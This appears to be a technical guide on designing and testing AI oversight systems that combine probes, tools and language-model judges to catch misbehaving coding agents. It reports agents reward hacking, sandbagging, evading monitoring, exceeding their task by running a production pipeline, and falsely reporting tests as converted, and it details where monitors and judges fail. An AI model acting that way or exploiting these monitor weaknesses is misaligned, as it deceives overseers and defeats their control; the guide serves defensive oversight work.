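| Check each claim in a separate call and show which ones the code refutes | +13 |
| Ask for a verdict before showing the notes | +5 |
| Ask for a verdict first, then show checked notes | +6 |

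The best instruction, which presented assurances as claims to verify, had looked like a highly significant improvement on the functions the team used to choose it. On new functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be chance. A builder who tries several prompts on the same cases will often pick one that did well by chance, and needs new cases to measure how well it works.

Separate checking passed such a test, with good evidence for one model and weak evidence for another. One model call receives the code and the tool's claims and marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear, with a quotation. The judge then sees the refuted claims in a separate list. On 300 new pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no change in accuracy under true notes. For qwen-plus, detection rose by 6 points under false assurances and fell by 5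 points under true notes, and both changes could be due to chance.

Showing the refuted claims may work better than hiding them because a refutation can warn the judge about a flaw. If the tool reported a check that the code doesn't contain, a note saying so points directly at the flaw. But the checking call also makes mistakes. In Liu and Gao's test, it wrongly refuted 45% of true concerns but only 2% of true assurances. A sensible variant would check only the assurances and pass the concerns through unchanged, but Liu and Gao did not test this.

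Warning the judge about a tool has had mixed results. In Shah and colleagues' study, a warning about a real defect, the missing entries, worked for three of four judges but also increased false alarms. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that neither telling a judge to disregard the earlier metadata nor asking it to reason step by step reduced the overall shift in scores, although telling it to disregard the metadata improved accuracy on the company data. Telling the judge specifically what a tool misses is therefore more promising than telling it to be careful. A builder who has measured the tool's coverage could also tell the judge how often the tool fails to flag bad cases, but these studies did not test that.

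Labelling tool output as less authoritative also had mixed effects. Calling the record an unverified note restored all of GPT-5.5's catches and almost none of Gemma's. In Yang and colleagues' search experiments, labelling results as low-reliability reduced error adoption only from 75.4% to 70.3% on average. Instructions to check conflicting results with further tool calls lowered adoption of wrong calculations from 40.2% to 30.4% and barely changed accuracy when results were correct.

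Shah and colleagues also gave the judges a code for reporting that the record and the texts conflicted. Gemini used it on 14 of the 24 affected standards, Gemma on 3, GPT-5.5 on 2 and Claude on none. The team added this test after seeing the main results, and did not count a reported conflict as a catch. An oversight system, though, could send sessions with reported conflicts to a person, which would make the code useful for a judge like Gemini. The code is easy to add, and the judges almost never used it on correct answers.

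Any separate check becomes another component that the system has to trust. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave language models the outputs of four detectors of network attacks, without the underlying traffic data. With one detector corrupted, the models' accuracy fell to between 50% and 72%, mostly because they gave no decision, while a vote weighted by the detectors' measured reliability stayed at 98%. With three detectors corrupted, adding an independent check that compared the traffic with stored examples raised accuracy from at most 8% to between 84% and 88%. The check alone was right every time, so the improvement came from it. When Zhang made the check unreliable, the system inherited its errors.

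When the judge rejects a bad finding, it has only its own ability to rely on. In the search experiments by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, a filter for Qwen2.5-7B rejected nearly all the misleading evidence at high levels of corruption, but the answers improved only modestly because the model knew too little without the search. If a judge alone misses 20 of 100 bad sessions, it would still miss those 20 after discarding a false assurance.

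The remedy depends on what the judge could use to check the finding. For the log check, a program can search the log again and confirm the result before the judge sees it. For a claim about what the code does, a separate call can quote the relevant lines. In the running example's cascade, this would add 5,085 calls, one for each session the judge reads. There is no line to quote for a probe's score, so it is safer to keep the score out of the judge's prompt and combine it with the judge's score afterwards.

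## Testing whether the judge ignores or dismisses tools that are right

A judge that is more suspicious of its tools' findings may also miss or reject correct ones. In the billing session, the log check correctly reports that the agent opened the password file, but this finding can fail to affect the verdict in three ways. If running the log check is optional, the judge may never run it. The judge may receive the report but discuss only the code changes. Or it may mention the report but reject it because the agent wrote in a comment that it needed the file.

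### A test for each failure

All three failures end in the same wrong verdict, so a builder has to examine the steps that led to it. The most useful test cases are sessions where the tool is right and the judge is wrong without it, because the tool can correct the verdict only in those sessions.

| Failure | Test | Sign of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The judge doesn't call the tool | Let the judge choose whether to run the tool, then repeat with a program that always runs it | Few calls in the log, and better verdicts when the program runs the tool |
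| The judge reads the finding without using it | Run the judge with and without the correct finding | The same verdict both times, and reasons that don't address the finding |
| The judge rejects the finding | Supply correct and incorrect findings, and require the judge to accept or reject each one with a reason | The judge rejects correct findings almost as often as incorrect ones |

These failures also need different repairs. If the judge neglects to run a tool, a program can run it automatically. If the judge doesn't use a finding, the builder can show the same model only the tool's output and ask what it means. If the model can't explain it, the output needs rewriting. If the judge rejects findings, the builder needs to know how often it rejects true ones and how often it rejects false ones. In the running example, the judge rejects 20% of the probe's true alarms and 99% of its false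 ones. A judge that rejected 99% of both would save people just as much work but would catch almost no real problems.

Losses at the three steps compound. Suppose a judge calls a tool in a third of cases, uses the result in 80% of those, and accepts 75% of the results it uses. The tool then affects only 20% of verdicts. Raising the tool's recall from 90% to 99% would increase the share of problems it helps to catch only from 18% to about 20%.

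### Tools that an investigating agent left unused

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much various tools help an agent investigate another model. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as hard-coding test answers, and not to admit it. The investigator, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one additional tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

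With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. One of the tools made the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format, which can reveal things that it hides when answering as an assistant. Adding this tool left the success rate at about 35%, and in two-thirds of the runs the investigator never called it. The team then built a version in which a second model wrote 20 or 100 varied texts and returned all the continuations at once. Success rose to 58.0%, but part of this gain probably comes from the larger number of samples. Measuring the effect of missing calls alone would require forcing the investigator to call the original tool.

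In other runs the investigator read good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. For models that hard-coded test answers, one tool returned features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles and code. For models that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, summaries of earlier conversations described exactly that, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

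Sheshadri and colleagues used two cheaper tests to separate the quality of a tool's output from how well the investigator used it. In one, Haiku 4.5 received the tool's outputs in a single prompt and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. In the other, a model that already knew the behaviour judged whether each output was strong evidence for it. If a tool does well only on the second test, its evidence is hard to recognise without already knowing the answer. The builder of an oversight system can run both tests on known bad sessions before running full trials.

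A tool can also narrow an investigator's search. Some investigators read summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that holds test conversations with a model. They questioned the model about a third as often as investigators without the summaries, and overall success fell to 30.9%. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without the summaries, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

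Liu and Gao saw something similar in a preliminary experiment with 30 pairs of flawed and fixed functions. Their model judged 10 pairs correctly without the analyser's notes and 11 with them. When the prompt presented the notes as a checklist, the model judged only 5 or 6 correctly, because it tended to call a function safe once it had worked through the list. A builder who makes the judge respond to every finding should therefore also test it on problems that no tool reports.

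How much a tool helped in *AuditBench* depended heavily on how the team had trained the hidden behaviour. On the hardest group of models, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is also a small model, and a stronger one may use its tools better. Guessing an unknown behaviour is harder than deciding whether one session is bad, so the size of these gaps may not carry over to judges.

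### Judges with web search and code execution

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, describe a system that picks the better of two answers and leaves the judge little choice about whether to use tools. A model first answered fixed questions about the text, such as whether running code might help, and a program then ran the matching tools. In a final call, a model read the results and chose between the answers. If no tool seemed useful, an ordinary judge decided.

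The effect of tools varied widely by task. On hard programming problems, one judge's agreement with the known correct choice rose from 38% to 72% when it had evidence from running the code. It had started below the 50% expected from guessing, possibly because GPT-4 had written the wrong solutions and the judges preferred its style. On long factual answers, web search raised a GPT-4o judge with a simple prompt from 63% to 81%. With a more detailed prompt, the judge reached 78% without tools and only 80% with them. On hard mathematics problems, the detailed prompt alone beat every version with tools. On simple coding tasks, where the stronger judges were already right more than 97% of the time, tools lowered agreement by up to 9 points.

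The team inspected 30 errors. In 9, the system had chosen the wrong tool, for example checking facts when the better answer was a refusal on safety grounds. Counting all tool calls would not reveal this, so a builder should count calls to the right tool. In 18, the judge was wrong both with and without tools. That doesn't prove that the judge ignored correct results, since the tool may have returned nothing helpful. Only a record of what the tool returned in each case can show whether it did.

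These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-era models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current judges. The comparison with a better prompt is still worth copying because it takes much less work than building a tool.

### When ignoring a tool is correct

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to decide whether candidate answers were correct according to a reference answer. They replaced each true reference with a false one that contradicted what the judges knew. In one case, they replaced the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon with someone who is not a footballer. The judges then assessed one candidate that matched the true answer and another that matched the false one.

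On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with true references to 49.8% with randomly chosen false ones. GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The drop almost disappeared when the false reference agreed with the judge's own belief, so the judges could do the task but resisted references that contradicted their beliefs.

This study measures accuracy as agreement with the reference. Judges lost marks for rejecting a false answer that the false reference supported, and this caused most of the drop. A judge that relied only on its own knowledge would have scored close to 0%, because it would also have accepted the true answer that the reference contradicted. A judge would score near 50% if it accepted an answer only when the reference and its own knowledge both supported it, which is often a sensible policy for an overseer.

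Whether the judge should follow a finding depends on whether the finding defines the standard or is evidence about a fact. If the company added a file to its protected list yesterday, the file is protected, and a judge that relies on older knowledge is wrong. A probe's alarm is only evidence, and better evidence can outweigh it. About 98% of the probe's alarms in the running example are false, so a judge that never dismissed one would add nothing to the probe.

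The prompt should state which kind each finding is, but that may not be enough. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning did not solve the problem in Lee and colleagues' tests. When a finding defines the standard, it is safer to have a program apply it than the judge.

The judges also resisted random false references more than plausible ones. GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions was 77.1% with plausible false references. If judges discount whatever seems unlikely, they may also dismiss correct alarms about serious misbehaviour, which is unlikely in any given session. A test set should therefore include some true findings that look implausible.

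### Measuring disagreement with kappa

A tool and a judge may also disagree because they check different things. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) asked agents which file in a code repository defines a given function or class. A deterministic check passed an answer if every file path, function and identifier in it came from a file that the agent had read. A judge saw the question, the tool calls and the answer, and decided whether the tool results supported every claim. Over 1,917 runs, the check passed 20.9% of answers and the judge passed 6.4%. They agreed on 77.6%.

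That agreement sounds high, but both usually said no, so they would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the probability that both pass an answer plus the probability that both fail it, if their verdicts are unrelated. Here it is 0.209 × 0.064 + 0.791 × 0.936, or 0.754. Kappa is therefore (0.776 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754), or 0.09, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

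For comparison, *Sifting the Noise* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) had two people label 50 alarms from a static analyser as real or false. They agreed on 86%, only about 8 points more, but their kappa was 0.725. They used the two labels fairly evenly, so chance agreement was about 49%.

The published figures also determine how often each combination of verdicts occurred:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
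|---|---|---|
| Check passes | 2.5% | 18.4% |
| Check fails | 3.9% | 75.2% |

Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge treats passing the check as necessary but not sufficient. If it did, it would never have passed an answer that failed the check. According to the table, however, the judge passed more answers that failed the check than answers that passed it.

A better explanation is that the check and the judge applied different standards. The check accepted only the contents of files the agent had opened as evidence, while the judge was told to accept any tool result. An answer naming a file that the agent had seen only in a directory listing could therefore fail the check and satisfy the judge. The check also passed "I don't know", because it contains no names to verify. When the prompt told agents to refuse if they lacked evidence, refusals made up 92% of the largest model's passing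 answers.

Meeting either standard is not the same as being correct. With the ordinary prompt, about half of the smallest model's answers passed the check, and more than nine in ten of those were wrong. About half of the largest model's answers were right, and all of them failed the check.

Kappa therefore can't show whether the check or the judge is better. In the running example, the probe and the judge are both useful detectors, and they agree on 94% of sessions, but their kappa is only 0.02. To find out which is right, people have to label a sample of each kind of disagreement by answering the same written question. If the builder wants the check and the judge to measure the same thing, the check's code and the judge's instructions should also define "supported" the same way.

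### Models that triage alarms

Static analysers provide good evidence about dismissals, because people can usually establish which alarms are real. *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 433 alarms at the Chinese technology company Tencent, of which 328 were false. Staff needed 10 to 20 minutes to check each one. With a basic prompt, GPT-4o removed 45% of the false alarms but also wrongly dismissed 34% of the real bugs. The best method, which did much better, used program analysis to extract the conditions under which the bug could occur, and an agent then worked out whether they could all hold.

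Xiong and Zhang tested coding agents that could open other files in the project before deciding. The table gives results from both studies, with counts calculated from the published rates. OpenHands and SWE-agent are the software frameworks that ran the models as agents.

| Alarms and model | False alarms dismissed | Real problems dismissed | False alarms removed per real problem lost |
|---|---|---|---|
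| Tencent, best method with Claude Opus 4 | 308 of 328 | 13 of 105 | 24 |
| Tencent, best method with GPT-4o | 321 of 328 | 26 of 105 | 12 |
| Java projects, GPT-5 in OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 | 2 |
| Java projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 | 11 |
| Java projects, DeepSeek in OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 | No losses |
| C and C++ projects, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent | 21 of 22 | 1 of 28 | 21 |

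GPT-5 in OpenHands correctly dismissed 93.3% of the false alarms in the Java projects, the highest rate, but it also dismissed two-thirds of the real problems. Reporting only the first figure would hide the worst tradeoff in the table. DeepSeek dismissed none of the real problems, but there were only 19, so its true rate of dismissing them could still be about 15%.

The code in the C and C++ projects was newer than the model's training data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. With a single prompt, the same model identified only 8 of the 22 false alarms. Xiong and Zhang attribute the improvement mainly to reading other files and working over several turns. A judge that can dismiss alarms should therefore be able to investigate them.

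The last column depends on the share of alarms that are real, which was 24% at Tencent and is 1.8% for the probe in the running example. A judge with the error rates in the first row would remove about 435 of the probe's false alarms for each real alarm it dismissed. The studies also have weaknesses. One author labelled nearly all the Java alarms, and Du and colleagues left out alarms that reviewers could not resolve. Those may be the hardest cases, so the real loss rate at Tencent could be higher.

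### What a dismissal costs

In the running example's cascade, the judge dismisses 4,945 of the probe's false alarms and 18 of its true ones. At ten minutes a session, dismissing the false alarms saves people about 824 hours of review. For each bad session missed, people avoid about 275 needless reviews (4,945 / 18), or 46 hours of work. The dismissals are worthwhile only if missing a bad session is less harmful than spending those 46 hours. That may be true if the bad session involves a rounding error hidden from the customer, but it clearly isn't if it involves a stolen customer database.

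The threshold is an average across all dismissals, and some are much riskier than others. Suppose, as before, that scores follow a bell curve and errors are independent. If the company lowered the judge's threshold until it caught 95% of the bad sessions it receives, people would review about 269 more good sessions and find 13.5 more bad ones, or about 20 needless reviews for each extra bad session found. The remaining dismissals would remove about 1,040 false alarms for each true alarm lost. A company that considers a miss as bad as 200 reviews should therefore have people review the borderline sessions and let the judge dismiss the rest.

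The result also depends on the judge's recall on the sessions the probe flags. If recall fell from 80% to 60%, the judge would dismiss 36 true alarms instead of 18, and the break-even point would drop to about 137 reviews.

If people confirm that the judge keeps dismissing a tool's alarms for the same good reason, it may be better to change the tool than to keep dismissing them. *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements* (2026) reports that refining the rules of CodeQL, a static analyser, removed 409 of 500 false alarms and kept 7 of 8 real ones. Eight real alarms are too few to measure well how many a refined rule loses, so a builder should test any refined rule on more known problems.

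### Rules for disagreement

The company can decide in advance what happens when a tool and the judge disagree. The rule should depend on what the tool can prove, as recorded in its written statement.

| Situation | Rule |
|---|---|
| A program has verified a violation | The finding stands, whatever the judge's verdict |
| A statistical tool has raised an alarm | The judge may dismiss it with a stated reason that a program or person can check |
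| A tool reports that all is well, or raises no alarm | This never closes a case alone |
| The conflict remains unresolved | A person decides |

The first rule takes up reviewers' time when a real violation turns out to be harmless. In the invented statement for the check on test files, only 6 of 40 alarms involved cheating. People would spend nearly six hours reviewing 34 harmless sessions to find the 6 bad ones. The finding that a file changed stands, but the judge can still explain why it changed, and the reviewer can use that explanation.

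Under the second rule, the judge must base each dismissal on a specific, verifiable fact, as it must for exceptions to a formula. If an analyser reports a missing check, for example, the judge might quote the line that performs it. A probe's alarm has no specific claim to refute, so the judge could instead list every sensitive action in the session and quote the authorisation for each. A program can compare the list with the log, and a person or a second model can check that the quotations authorise the actions.

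Some good sessions will fail this test. If 5% of the judge's correct dismissals failed it, people would have 247 more sessions to review, which would take 41 hours. If the rule also recovered 9 of the 18 lost sessions, each recovery would require about 27 needless reviews. These figures are invented, and none of the studies above tested such a rule. The nearest evidence is Liu and Gao's test of separate checking, which helped one model.

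Under the third rule, a case is a session that at least one component has flagged. A cascade also closes the 94,915 sessions that the probe doesn't flag, but that is a decision about cost, and the company needs random samples to justify it. The rule guards against false assurances, but it adds needless reviews. If the judge reads every session, it flags 957 that the probe doesn't, and 8 of those are bad. Reviewing them all means about 119 needless reviews for each bad session found. A company that considers a miss as bad as 200 needless reviews should accept this. But it would also accept the judge's dismissals of probe alarms, because checking those would take an average of 275 needless reviews for each bad session found.

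Tencent's code review shows how the fourth rule can work in practice. A second reviewer examines every alarm that a developer has marked as false, and more senior reviewers handle any that remain unresolved. The second review raises the time spent on a false alarm from about 10 minutes to 20. In the running example, if the judge left 2% of the flagged sessions unresolved, people would have to review about 102 more sessions, which would add 17 hours to the cascade's 20.

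A program should detect these conflicts by comparing the tool's finding with the judge's verdict, because judges may not report them. Only one of the four judges in Shah and colleagues' study often used the code for a conflict. The reviewer should see the original evidence as well as both conclusions, because people also follow wrong advice. If reviewers can't handle every conflict, they should start with the riskiest. The system should record the rest as unreviewed so that no one later mistakes them for cleared cases.

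## Testing the whole system before and during use

Even if a probe and a judge each work as well as they did in testing, the whole system can still miss bad sessions, for example because nobody connected one of the company's agents to the monitoring. A builder therefore needs an acceptance test that the complete system must pass before anyone relies on it.

### The acceptance test

The test runs the tools alone, the judge alone and the combination on the same cases. Suppose the billing company collects 200 bad sessions and 10,000 good ones. At the rates in the running example, the results would be:

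| | Bad sessions caught, of 200 | False alarms, of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 180 | 500 |
| Judge alone | 160 | 100 |
| Probe, then judge | 144 | 5 |

The combination catches the fewest bad sessions, so a builder who looked only at recall would reject it. But the judge alone would catch only about 90 if its threshold were strict enough to give 5 false alarms, as in the earlier comparison. With so few false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 per 10,000, so the builder should test more ordinary traffic. This takes little work when bad sessions are rare, because people only need to check the flagged sessions.

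Using the same cases also makes it easier to tell a real improvement from chance. Suppose a fused score catches 10 more bad sessions than the judge. If it catches 14 that the judge misses and misses 4 that the judge catches, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 3% of the time. If the numbers are 40 and 30, the chance is about 28%.

The builder should also report misses by layer, including sessions the system never monitored and sessions that reviewers wrongly cleared. For example, monitoring might not run on 5% of sessions, and reviewers might clear 10% of the bad sessions that reach them.

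| Stage | Bad sessions left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the test | 200 | |
| Monitoring runs | 190 | 10 |
| Probe flags the session | 171 | 19 |
| Judge flags the session | 137 | 34 |
| Reviewer confirms the problem | 123 | 14 |

The system's recall is therefore about 62%, even though the probe and judge perform exactly as measured. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) recommends measuring detection end to end in this way, with particular attention to human reviewers.

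A correct verdict should count as a catch only if the judge gives the right reason. If the judge flags the billing session because the agent opened the password file, it may have overlooked the branch that returns the expected totals. One monitor prompt in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) makes reasons easy to score. Every command in the transcript has a number, and the monitor must return only the numbers of the commands that carry out a reward hack. A program can compare those numbers with the commands that the builder knows contain the fault. It should give partial credit, because people may disagree about where a multi-step hack begins.

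The results also have to include sessions without a verdict. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) checked whether agents had reached their answers without doing the work. For Gemini, the published rates imply that 25 of 97 runs were reward hacks and 28 had no verdict. The hack rate was therefore 25.8% of all runs, or 36.2% of runs with a verdict. If every run without a verdict was also a hack, the rate would be 54.6% of all runs. A judge that fails on very long sessions creates the same uncertainty, so the test should count a bad session with no verdict as a miss unless the system sends it to a person.

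### Planted faults and sample size

Few companies have 200 real bad sessions, so most test cases will contain planted faults, which the builder adds deliberately. If a system has recall R and the faults are independent, the chance that it catches all n faults is Rⁿ. A system with 90% recall has a 4.7% chance (0.9²⁹) of catching 29 out of 29 faults, so that result is enough to show recall above 90% at 95% confidence. Catching 28 out of 28 is not quite enough, because the same system has a 5.2% chance of doing so.

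| Recall to show, at 95% confidence | Faults needed with no misses | Faults needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 99% | 299 | 473 |

Even a good system, with a true recall of 95%, would catch all 29 faults in the smallest test only 23% of the time, so the builder should plan a larger test and decide beforehand how many misses to accept. Adding faults after a miss until the numbers look good would invalidate the confidence figure.

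The numbers in the table apply to each kind of misbehaviour separately. A company that wants to show recall above 90% for each of five kinds needs at least 145 faults, 29 of each kind. Rewrites of the same fault are not independent tests, so they do not count separately towards the 29.

A similar calculation applies to good sessions. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), reviewers raised no false alarms on 38 honest runs, but the 95% confidence interval for the false alarm rate extended to 9.1%. At that rate, the company would have about 9,000 false alarms.

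The test also needs harmless edits that resemble the planted faults, because a detector may react to signs of editing. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* inserted the correct answer into runs that its detector had cleared. When nothing in the run accounted for the answer, the detector flagged 36 of 38 runs. When code in the run had produced the answer, it flagged 2 of 45. The detector was therefore responding to the missing work and not just to the inserted value. With 38 faults, its true recall could still be as low as about 82%.

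### Why planted faults may be easier to catch

A planted fault may leave traces that a real one wouldn't. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, used a language model to insert faults into coding sessions, and the model sometimes wrote a tool's result without a matching tool call. Apollo filtered out implausible sessions, but any with undetected traces would have remained.

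Builders also tend to plant faults that they already know how to describe, while real faults may be less obvious. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, reports on 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, which doesn't look like an attack, an agent removed a failing test that it had been unable to convert, then reported that the integration tests were converted.

Some misbehaviour is also visible only across several sessions. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, point out that judges reading one record at a time miss such cases. A test can't measure this weakness if each planted fault is contained in a single session. The test's builder could split a fault across sessions, so that the agent copies a password in one and uses it in a later one.

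Real cases are the best check on whether planted faults are realistic. Zhang found severe cases of overselling success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of the sessions. At that rate, a random sample of 1,500 sessions would contain about 30 of each. For behaviour as rare as that in the running example, finding 30 cases would take about 30,000 sessions, so planted faults are still necessary. If the system catches nearly all the planted faults but far fewer of the real ones, the builder should report the two rates separately and redesign the planted faults.

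### How much depends on the judge

Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) compares 16 language models as judges. The team inserted failures into real coding sessions to make 2,904 trajectories (full records of an agent's work). The failures included exposed passwords, ignored instructions and unauthorised deletions. Each judge rated the severity of the failure from 1 to 10, using a written scale.

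Apollo used two measures. Spearman's rank correlation shows how closely the judge's ordering of the trajectories matches the reference ordering, with 1 for a perfect match. The ordering matters if people review the 50 worst sessions. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the judge's scores and the reference scores, and it matters if every score of 7 or more triggers a review.

The best single judge, Claude Opus 4.8, had a rank correlation of 0.90. But even good judges gave the same session very different scores. In one session, an agent that was supposed to fix a bug and write tests also ran a full production pipeline, which changed live data. The reference severity was 8. GPT-5.5 gave it 7, Opus 4.8 gave it 5, and Sonnet 4.6 recognised the violation but gave it only 2. In another session, an agent saved a website token that was meant to be public. The reference severity was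 2, but GPT-5.5 gave it 7 and Opus 4.8 gave it 3.

With an alarm threshold of 7, GPT-5.5 would flag both sessions and Opus 4.8 would flag neither. A company that replaces its judge therefore has to set the threshold again, even if the new judge ranks sessions better.

Averaging several judges' scores helped, particularly when the judges came from different companies. The average of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had a rank correlation of 0.92. Running one model several times helped less, because its scores were off in the same direction each time. The errors of some pairs of Claude models correlated as highly as 0.78. By the formula for effective votes, two such judges count as only about 1.1 independent ones.

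The study's main weakness is that its reference scores also came from language models. That group of models was told which failure the team had inserted, and its scores matched Apollo's own view in 99 of 100 cases checked by hand, but it may share biases with the judges. The judges were also told which kind of failure to look for. Apollo did not report recall or false-positive rates, so a builder can use the study to choose which judges to test but not to predict how many alarms they will raise.

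The best way to use a judge also depends on the model. *No One Monitor Fits All* (2026) tested five models with five monitoring strategies on two types of task. Blind debate, in which the judge reads other models' arguments about the agent's work but not the record itself, had the highest average across the models. It raised GPT-4o's AUROC by 0.31, but GPT-5 needed only direct monitoring. Weaker models such as GPT-4o-mini gained less from any strategy.

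More context sometimes made the results worse, because the agent's reasoning misled judges on reward hacking tasks. The models are old, so their ranking is probably out of date. The acceptance test should include a version of the judge that doesn't see the agent's reasoning, and the company should choose its strategy by testing with the judge it will use.

### What a high detection rate leaves out

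In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised three false alarms for every two real catches. The primary source appears to be Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which used human-labelled transcripts from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately hiding an ability).

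The sandbagging figure is a less certain guide to real use because, in most of those cases, someone had instructed the model to sabotage the task and then edited the instruction out of its reasoning. Hall and Thompson also wanted to test Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs under the original prompt. A builder should also check for refusals, since a judge that refuses to label the most alarming sessions may miss the ones that matter most.

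At the error rates above, an auditor would raise 3,000 false alarms for 2,000 catches if about 3% to 4% of cases were bad. In the running example, where 0.1% are bad, an auditor with 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate would raise about 51 false alarms for each catch (4,995 for 98 in 100,000 cases).

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but don't seem suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case. The estimate works by subtracting the expected false alarms:

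estimated share of bad cases = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

The judge in the running example flags 1.079% of sessions, so the formula gives (1.079% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 0.1%, which is correct. But if the false-positive rate has risen to 1.1% and nobody has noticed, the estimate is 0.23%, more than twice the true figure. If 2% of sessions were bad, the same error would raise the estimate only to 2.1%. The method therefore works well for common misbehaviour but poorly for behaviour much rarer than the judge's false alarms.

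People and models both struggle to resolve such doubts at scale. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, which involved about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis and still warned that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent under review.

### Upkeep

The builder should repeat the acceptance test after any change of tool, prompt, judge or monitored model. A new monitored model is easy to overlook because nothing in the monitoring software changes. In *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, an automated audit missed 38 of 505 reward hacks (7.5%). It missed 6 of 22 (27%) for GLM-5.2 and 8 of 31 (26%) for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with about 5% for the other models combined. AISI also reports that several properties that make AI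 systems possible to monitor are weakening, so passing the test with last year's agent is poor evidence that the system will work with the current one.

Each repetition should include the old cases, for comparison, and some new ones. Without new cases, a team that keeps adjusting its prompts after each test will eventually fit them to the old cases. Apollo Research's agenda for monitoring research likewise calls for data sources that are easy to refresh and can follow changes in the monitored agents.

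Between tests, the system can alert its operators when a tool's flag rate changes. The probe flags 5,085 of 100,000 sessions on average. If sessions were independent, chance would rarely change this number by more than about 210. But sessions from one client resemble each other, so the number can vary more than that, and the operators should base the alert thresholds on the variation in past weeks. They also need alerts for individual clients and tools, because a fall for one can cancel a rise for another in the overall rate.

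The company could not detect a fall in the probe's recall from 90% to 60% by watching the flag rate, because the fall removes only 30 flags. To detect it, the company can add about 30 planted faults to each batch, of which the cascade should catch about 22. If an alert went off whenever the cascade caught 14 or fewer, the company would get a false alert less than 1% of the time and would notice the fall in recall in about half of all batches. Reviewers shouldn't know which sessions contain planted faults, but the software must be able to remove those sessions before they affect a customer or the company's statistics.

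People should also review a random sample of sessions at every stage, including flagged sessions that a later stage discarded. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* describes a developer whose offline monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week and escalates about 50 to people. To show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 of the discarded flags is a real problem, people would have to review a random sample of about 3,000 and find no real problems. At ten minutes each, that would take 500 hours, but the developer can spread the work over several months if the system doesn't change.

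Random checks can also deter misconduct by agents that know about them. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows with an economic model that even rare audits can do this if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and agents can't learn in advance which cases will be audited. The company should therefore choose its samples unpredictably and store its logs where the agent can't edit them.

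Every override needs a record of the tool's finding, the judge's verdict and reason, the versions of both components, and the result of any later human review. Without review results, nobody can tell whether a new version of the judge that dismisses 98% of a tool's alarms instead of 90% has become better at recognising false alarms or worse at recognising real ones.

The company can use the same reviewed cases for recalibration, which means adjusting thresholds or probabilities to match the observed results. The cases must include a random sample of unflagged sessions, or the recalibration will correct only for false alarms.

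### What an outside assessor should ask

An outside assessor may have to judge a system from figures its owner chose to publish. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a fellowship report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examines what Anthropic and OpenAI disclose about offline monitoring, which reviews agents' actions after they happen. Both companies test this monitoring with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts containing planted misbehaviour.

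The report concludes that outsiders can't tell from the published information how well either system works. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag the attacks, but not how many of those flags reach a person after later filtering. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything that employees independently flagged, which reveals little if employees notice only obvious cases. The report's five recommendations are a good starting list for an assessor.

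| What to ask for | Why |
|---|---|
| Share of agent output that is monitored, by type of deployment | A high overall share can hide an unmonitored deployment |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach human review | Later filters can discard a correct flag |
| Share of those attacks that reviewers escalate | Reviewers can clear a real problem |
| Time between an attack and its detection | The damage may already be done |
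| Evidence that the synthetic attacks resemble real ones | Otherwise the detection rates may be too high |

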